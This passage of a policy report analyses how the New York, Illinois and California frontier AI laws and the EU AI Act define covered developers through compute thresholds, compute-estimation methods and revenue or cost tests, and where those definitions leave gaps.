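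Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Most of the replacement follows California's law, but New York added the shorter deadline for incident reports, the disclosure statement and the office that collects the reports and statements.

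### Registering in New York by 1 January 2027

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after the original act became law to 1 January 2027. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but the bill text contradicts this. Ninety days from 19 December ended around 19 March, so the original version seems to have been in effect for about a week before Hochul signed the amendment.

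New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, runs the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul presented DIGIT on 21 September 2026 and named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was the office's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though existing department staff were already working on the law.

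The department launched its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to use it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Early reports, such as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), suggested instead that companies had to register in November, with the other duties following in January.

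From that day, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This differs from a licence requirement because DIGIT does not have to approve the model or the developer. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only those with at least 50%.

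The standard filing does not have to include a compute figure, although DIGIT can ask for more information. A company therefore decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and officials cannot check that decision from the filing alone. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memorandum on whether they are covered, recording their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue and connections to New York. The EU, by contrast, asks for the provider's compute estimate.

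In New York, DIGIT must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The EU has yet to produce a comparable public list. Rivals, journalists and employees will be able to see which companies are missing, but they will still need evidence of how much compute those companies used.

After registering, developers submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The department asks for each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, so the one for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April unless the developer has agreed another schedule with DIGIT. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.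 Infobae notes that this warning does not replace the report to DIGIT.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched a state-funded research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it cannot test models before release.

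### Illinois keeps 10^26 and adds audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the signing to 7 July. The engrossed bill, the version that passed the Senate, is published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and has the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue line as California and New York. The online text shows the threshold as "1026" instead of 10^26 because the formatting has lost the superscript.

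Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. One difference in the engrossed bill could matter for unfinished training runs. The bill covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power, but omits California's reference to computing power the person intends to use. A developer with 4 × 10^25 operations completed and 2 × 10^26 planned therefore has a better argument in Illinois than in California that it is not yet a frontier developer.

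Illinois requires transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audits a year later. During that year, large frontier developers must still summarise risk assessments made under frameworks that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because the same companies generally already need a framework for California and New York.

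From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before this duty begins. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

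The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The engrossed bill requires the auditor to check whether the developer has met its duties and followed its own framework, but not to test the model, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. The audits are therefore more limited than Morrison Foerster's description of them as safety audits of frontier models.

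Illinois also requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation that follows. The bill encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models too.

New York and Illinois allow for future federal rules. DIGIT can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of New York's incident reports if it receives copies. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal standard for the whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

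### Enforcement so far and other states

On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged whistleblower complaints from people who work in the AI industry. Such complaints could be especially useful for determining whether the act applies, because a company's own engineers know how many operations a training run used, and officials may have no other way to find out about an unreleased model.

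Numerous states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). They have generally used consumer protection laws, which do not require a state to prove that the model involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York and Illinois acts cannot lead to penalties until they take effect in January.

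According to Crowell & Moring, the laws of California, New York and Illinois now form a de facto national standard for frontier developers. The Legal 500 also lists Connecticut and Colorado among states with recent AI laws, on subjects from frontier models to algorithmic pricing, but it does not attribute a 10^26 threshold to either. Cities in California and Illinois are unlikely to add their own thresholds, because Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state and California's SB 53 overrides local rules on them.

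## Which operations count, and whose

A developer has to estimate a model's training compute, either from the machines it used or from the model's design, and decide which of its computations to count. The European Commission has published guidance on how to do both. California and New York left both to the developer, apart from one sentence about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

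The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reached on average. U is well below 100% because chips spend part of any run waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts U at 20% to 60% for language models.

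The model-based method is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, and it needs no information about the machines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which are two of the six operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. This count holds for a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some groups of parameters work on each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold. Using the full trillion for P would give 1.2 × 10^26 and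 wrongly place the model above all of them.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of the state threshold. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included that computation and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

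The hardware formula can be used to check the figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Performing that many operations would have taken about 67 days at 40% utilisation, 134 days at 20% and 45 days at 60%. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used and for how long, but not their utilisation, can therefore still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of three.

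The hardware and model-based methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. A hardware estimate counts everything the chips did, including work that the rules exclude, but misses any work done on another company's machines. A model-based estimate can separate the stages of training, but an official can check it only with details of the design and data that companies usually keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, but they would require providers to report both figures and then take an average. Their main text specifies the geometric mean, while their annex specifies the harmonic mean. For estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, this choice changes the result by less than 2%.

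The European Commission lets a provider use any method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, and still have given an acceptable estimate. The Commission does not explain how it would treat a provider whose careful estimate fell just below the threshold and later proved too low. A model like Llama 3.1 405B would be far above the threshold even with a 30% error. California and New York set neither a method nor a margin of error in their definitions.

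All operations count equally in the EU, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips typically work twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so H has to match the format the developer used. The treatment of integer arithmetic is less certain. The state thresholds cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU threshold covers only floating-point ones. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions, and suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. But they reach that figure by comparing how much energy the operations use, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to count every operation equally at any precision.

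### What goes into the total

In a recital to the AI Act, legislators described cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that by default counts everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it updates those parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, but the expert group behind it had advised the Commission during the drafting. The study does not represent the Commission's position,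 and the Commission chose a different rule on several points.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and New York statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | No express rule |
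| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count | No express rule |
| Testing and red-teaming | Does not count | Does not count | No express rule |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Does not count | Usually does not count | No express rule |
| Averaging the weights of several models | Compute of all the models counts | Shared base counts once, then each model's own training | No express rule |
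| Building a mixture of experts from finished models | Compute of all the models counts | Only the largest model's compute counts | No express rule |

The choice of rule matters most for synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses an older model with 400 billion parameters to generate another 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains the new model on that. This training adds only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but generating the text took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Because the Commission's rule counts the rejected text too, it gives a total of 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, compared with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the study's rule.

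Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text because other developers could train on the same text. They also don't want to penalise a company for generating data that another company could buy. And officials could hardly tell from a dataset which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer threw away. These are good practical reasons, but they concede that the recital expressly lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission has the stronger legal argument. Oddly, though, the Commission's exception for public data would apparently let the company in the example get back below the threshold by publishing the text.

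Reinforcement learning also involves generating data. A model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The attempts can take far more compute than the training. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained only on games against itself, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the games reflected the program's skill at the time and would have had much less value for training another model. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data leads to the same result. California and New York name reinforcement learning in their definitions, and a developer would struggle to argue that the attempts are not part of it.

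Other kinds of post-training use very little compute. The Allen Institute for AI used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, for the 405-billion-parameter version of its Tülu model. This step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an 80,000th of the compute used to train the original model. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of such operations if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. The Commission offers no such exemption. Its 30% margin covers uncertainty in an estimate, so a provider could not honestly use it to leave out operations it knows about.

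The compute used to train a larger "teacher" model does not count toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 3 × 10^24 to train the student, the student's total is 3 × 10^24 plus, in the EU, the compute used to generate any private training data with the teacher. But the European Commission mentions distillation as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so a model that a company distills from its own teacher might share the teacher's systemic-risk status.

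If a company averages the weights of three models, each of which it trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for both the Commission and Erben and colleagues. They differ on a mixture of experts built from existing models. Erben and colleagues would count ten models of 10^25 FLOP each as 10^25 in total, reasoning that the combination mainly draws on abilities its parts already had. The Commission's wording leads to 10^26, since it adds the compute behind any existing weights that go into a new model. The Commission's rule is harder to evade, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use their lower count to hide compute. If the models stay separate and software only chooses between them, Erben and colleagues do not add their compute together.

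The Commission excludes exploratory experiments because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. If a training run fails and engineers resume from a copy saved halfway through, the compute used before that copy was saved has to count because it shaped the final weights. Compute used between the save and the failure presumably does not count. A provider using the hardware formula may also leave out calculations that its chips repeated only to save memory. None of these totals includes compute used when people use the finished model.

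The California and New York laws each give developers one sentence on what to count, which says that the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Neither law defines "material". The word "include" suggests that the list is not complete, so an attorney general could argue that generating synthetic data is part of training. A developer could reply that it was only preparing data, as if it had licensed a library of books. For a model at 9 × 10^25 operations before synthetic data is counted, that dispute could decide whether the law applies.

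### When the EU holds a modifier responsible

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become a provider itself. The Act does not give a number for when a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission supplied an indicator. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave this figure in July.

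The 10^23 figure comes from another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission examined eight models of roughly that size (600 million to 3.8 billion parameters) and estimated their training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value during the consultation, but then dropped some smaller academic and non-profit models from its examples as unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possible ones.

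The indicator is less strict than the systemic-risk presumption. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be. The count is also narrower, since providers of models without systemic risk include only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This is close to the rule the study proposed for the higher threshold.

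A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones.

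For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold for a modifier is a third of the original training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.5 × 10^25 does. If the original has systemic-risk status, the Commission presumes that the second company's version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has no such status, the threshold for modifiers is 2 × 10^24. A company above it has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added.

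Sometimes the modifier does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic-risk status;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

These figures can be much lower than the true third. If the company modifying the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model could not find out how much compute was used to train it, the company would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the 2 × 10^24 that would otherwise apply. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the original model's training compute. They also need to know whether the original has systemic-risk status, which is difficult to find out while the Commission has no public list.

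The one-third rule leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to another company's 9 × 10^24 model. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original compute and normally does not become a provider. The original provider has no reason to count training it did not do. A model above the threshold could then reach the market without anyone having to notify the Commission. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier had used 3.5 × 10^24, it would have become the provider, and the original 9 × 10^24 would have counted toward its total. In the first case, the Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the modifier is a provider, since the one-third rule is only an indication.

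The rule applies only to downstream companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, so an original provider cannot use it to start a new count. The line between original provider and downstream company is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service and never receives the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and treats control of the weights as an important factor, which points toward the original provider.

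The Commission expects few companies to reach the one-third threshold at present. Fine-tuning usually takes a small share of total compute, and Erben and colleagues estimated it at about 1% of pre-training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. But the share is growing for some models. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step, they estimated post-training at about 20% of total compute, or a quarter of its pre-training compute. A company that ran post-training on that scale on someone else's model would come close to the threshold.

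### Inherited compute in the state laws

California and New York have no one-third rule. Both count modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", wording that the New York State Senate took from California. That wording clearly covers a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer.

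If a different company adds the 3 × 10^25 operations, whether the modified model is a frontier model depends on whose training "original training run" refers to. The phrase may mean the run behind the preceding model, whoever carried it out, in which case the modified model has 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. Or it may mean only the modifying company's own original run, in which case the company's total is 3 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model.

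The definition of a frontier developer favours the modifying company on either reading. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. On an ordinary reading, the person must itself have used that much compute. The modifying company has used 3 × 10^25 operations and the original developer 8 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, even if their combined work produced a frontier model. A prosecutor could answer that the definition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, so inherited compute also counts for the modifying company.

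Under that argument, if someone released a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for anyone to download, every business that made a material change to it would become a frontier developer and owe a transparency report when it released its version. The legislatures probably did not intend this for a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own customer service. Under the narrower reading, however, a company could make large and dangerous changes to someone else's frontier model without being covered, as long as its own training used no more than 10^26 operations.

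The laws are similarly unclear about corporate groups. The $500 million revenue test expressly combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but the compute test refers only to what "the person" has used. If two subsidiaries of one group each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, they could argue that neither had reached the threshold. A court might well treat them as one developer, even without express wording on affiliates in the compute test.

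## Revenue and cost tests added to the compute line

Lawmakers in California and New York first combined the compute threshold with a training-cost test, and later replaced that test with one based on the developer's revenue. A cost test exempts cheap training runs, which become more common as computing prices fall. Under a revenue test, a company with low sales is exempt no matter how much investor money it spends on training.

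### From training cost to company revenue

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not treat its computing as free. The bill also covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

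Supporters used the cost test to reassure start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June hearing analysis, stressed that the bill covered only models with over $100 million in computing costs and that only the legislature could change that figure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models", which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up of academics and policy experts. Its June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

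Wiener's 8 July 2025 text of SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that, unlike New York's bill, it had no dollar threshold. A week later Wiener agreed to add one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the 16 July hearing, says a large developer would also need more than $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee took the figure from a proposal Anthropic had published on 7 July. The proposal suggested two possible tests, revenue of around $100 million or spending of around $1 billion a year on research and development or capital, but only the revenue test went into the bill.

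The same amendments seem to have removed a legislative finding that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The published copy no longer shows strikethrough, but the later findings are relettered as if one had been deleted. If the finding was right, the threshold did not cover any small start-ups that needed protection.

In September the revenue threshold rose to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among changes that Wiener made "to address opposition concerns", but gives no reason for the figure. The bill also gained its lower tier of duties at this point. A frontier developer with $40 million in revenue, which would have had no duties under the July amendments, now had to publish a basic transparency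 report and report serious incidents. A frontier developer with $300 million went from the full set of duties to the basic ones.

New York took longer to add a revenue test to its RAISE Act. According to the New York State Senate, the bill introduced in March 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million on compute. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added a $100 million cost test to the definition of a frontier model. It kept the total spending test for developers and applied the $5 million threshold to distilled models.

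New York's bill still had a spending test in December 2025, when Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* contrasted it with California's revenue test. Governor Hochul negotiated the switch to a revenue test. According to National Law Review, she wanted to align New York with California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That reason leaves open whether revenue is a better guide to risk than training cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* considered both designs successful at covering the most advanced developers.

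| Bill | Compute threshold | Money test | Developers that pass only the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost over $100 million; fine-tuning cost over $10 million | No duties |
| SB 53, text of 8 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None | All duties |
| SB 53, amendments of 16 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue over $100 million | No duties |
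| SB 53, text of 5 September 2025, later signed | Over 10^26 | Revenue with affiliates over $500 million | Basic duties |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Over 10^26; none for distilled models | Training cost over $100 million, or over $5 million for distilled models; developer's total spending on frontier models over $100 million | No duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue with affiliates over $500 million | Basic duties |

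### How falling prices narrow a cost test

The cost of a run depends on the price of an hour on one chip and the speed the chip sustains:

cost = price per chip-hour × operations ÷ (3,600 × FLOP per second)

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that runs at 40% utilisation sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and meets the $100 million test in SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and neither bill covers it.

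| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to exceed both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

At $2 an hour, the cost test makes no difference, because every run above 10^26 operations already costs more than $100 million. The commentary *rtfb the raise act* predicted that the $100 million condition would decide which models New York covered and limit the law to a handful of laboratories. On these assumptions, it would do so only at prices below $1.44 an hour. Below that price, a run needs more than 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the compute needed for coverage rises as prices fall, without any vote in the legislature.

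A training run can fall below the cost threshold without a drop in hourly prices. If a new chip is twice as fast and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $87 million. Good engineering also lowers the cost. At $2 an hour, a company that runs the original chips at 60% utilisation pays about $93 million and is not covered, while a competitor that performs the same number of operations at 40% utilisation is covered.

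AGORA's copy of SB 1047 also shows that the $100 million cost threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer prices from 2026. With 3% inflation, it would have reached about $106 million after two years, and a training run at the compute threshold would have fallen outside the law at prices below about $1.53 an hour. The cost test would also have limited how far a state agency could tighten the law by lowering the compute threshold, which it could have done from 2027. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that figure would have covered no additional models.

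Under both bills, developers would have calculated costs themselves, using market prices "as reasonably assessed" by the developer. New York counted only the "final training run", which leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments. An average cloud price also has to combine prices for old and new chips, and for short rentals and multi-year contracts. Two honest developers could calculate different costs for the same run, and near $100 million the difference would decide whether the law applied. The Working Group, which the committee quoted in July, considered training compute more attractive than monetary cost partly because costs are hard to compare across developers.

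A revenue test avoids these problems because it applies to the company instead of the training run, and companies already record their sales. It also tends to cover more companies over time, as inflation and growth push them past a fixed $500 million. Its main weakness is delay, because the state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company with $200 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would remain in the basic tier until the end of 2027, even if it released its most capable model that spring.

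### The distillation clause in the 2025 RAISE Act

Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the training compute, so it is an obvious way around a 10^26 threshold. The New York State Senate's 2025 text therefore included a second definition of a frontier model, with no minimum number of operations. It covered a model distilled from one that met the main definition, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. On the assumptions above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or about 1/28 of the main threshold.

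The clause was narrower than it looks because the bill's duties applied only to large developers, those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $10 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. It would have needed more than ten such models to count as a large developer. In practice, the clause would mostly have extended the duties to smaller models from companies that had already trained a large one.

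The definition also had gaps. It covered only "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns from examples, so a developer could have argued that it excluded reinforcement learning in which the larger model scored the smaller one's attempts. The larger model also had to meet the main definition, with its 10^26 operations and $100 million cost, so a model distilled from an already distilled model was outside the clause, however capable it was. The 2026 amendment removed the clause.

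### Laboratories, subsidiaries and foreign developers

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. That would cover the computing costs of about twenty training runs at the state threshold, at $139 million each. Because the revenue test doesn't count investment, the company could train a model well above 10^26 operations and remain in the basic tier. Whether it has done so is not public.

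A laboratory like this would still have basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. But if it kept its model private for two years while using it for research, it would not have to provide a transparency report or summaries of the risks from internal use, and officials might not learn that the model existed unless something went wrong. The spending test Anthropic had proposed as an alternative could have covered such a company in any year when it spent $1 billion.

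The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward the total for its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI took over the social network X in 2025, so X's advertising sales count toward xAI's total even if xAI's models earn little. The July amendments had referred only to the revenue of "the person" who trained the model, which might have let a frontier laboratory with a rich parent company stay below the line. The final definition sets no percentage of ownership at which control begins, so a cloud company with a 30% stake in a start-up may or may not control it, depending on voting rights and contracts.

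Compute, more than revenue, often determines whether foreign developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as large frontier developers. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the state threshold, so DeepSeek's revenue is irrelevant for that model. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has far more than $500 million in revenue and would become a large frontier developer with its first model above 10^26 operations.

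New York's RAISE Act applies to developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. If a foreign start-up below the revenue threshold publishes the weights of a frontier model, it must meet the law's basic duties but faces no penalties, and an American cloud company that offers the model to its customers has no duties for hosting it. If the start-up had $600 million in revenue, it could face penalties, although New York could find it hard to collect them from a company with no American assets.

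### Sparing small firms and the cliff at $500 million

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies that "are less likely to develop powerful models". This is a good reason for a compute threshold but a weaker one for a revenue test, which matters only for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that can spend $139 million on computing can probably afford to write a safety framework too. The better argument for an exemption is that a young laboratory may have few staff to handle quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, annual audits.

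Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) criticized the revenue threshold from the opposite side. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, they argued that SB 53 should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. They quoted Newsom's Working Group, which had found developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The Working Group was concerned that a size test can miss small companies such as DeepSeek, which can develop influential and potentially risky models, and can cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI.

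SB 53 avoids the second problem because a bank or supermarket chain with no frontier model has no duties, whatever its revenue. The first problem is real, but DeepSeek is a poor example of it, because a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations would fall below the compute threshold even without the revenue test. The business groups overstated the exemption when they wrote that the bill covered only models from developers with at least $500 million in revenue, since smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties. Their point about risk still stands, and it resembles Newsom's objection, when he vetoed SB 1047, that the bill focused on the most expensive models. Legislators nevertheless added a further exemption based on size after that veto.

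A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million moves from a short list of duties with no penalties to the full list, with penalties in California of up to $1 million per violation. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid this, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue. A company that expected to finish the year just over $500 million might delay billing until January, which would postpone its full duties by a year. For a fast-growing company, the postponement could matter more than the penalty, because several generations of models could come out in that time.

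Restructuring would be more difficult. A large company cannot escape the revenue test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, since the subsidiary would still be an affiliate, so it would have to give up control. For example, five companies might each take a 20% stake in a joint laboratory with no customers. If none of them controlled it, the laboratory could train frontier models with no revenue that counted toward the $500 million threshold.

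Earlier bills addressed avoidance more directly. According to the committee's analysis, SB 1047 directed courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had structured themselves to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability. Under the 2025 RAISE Act, if a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over its duties. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training, so it does not obviously cover a company that buys a finished model without buying control of its developer.

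### Regulating companies or models

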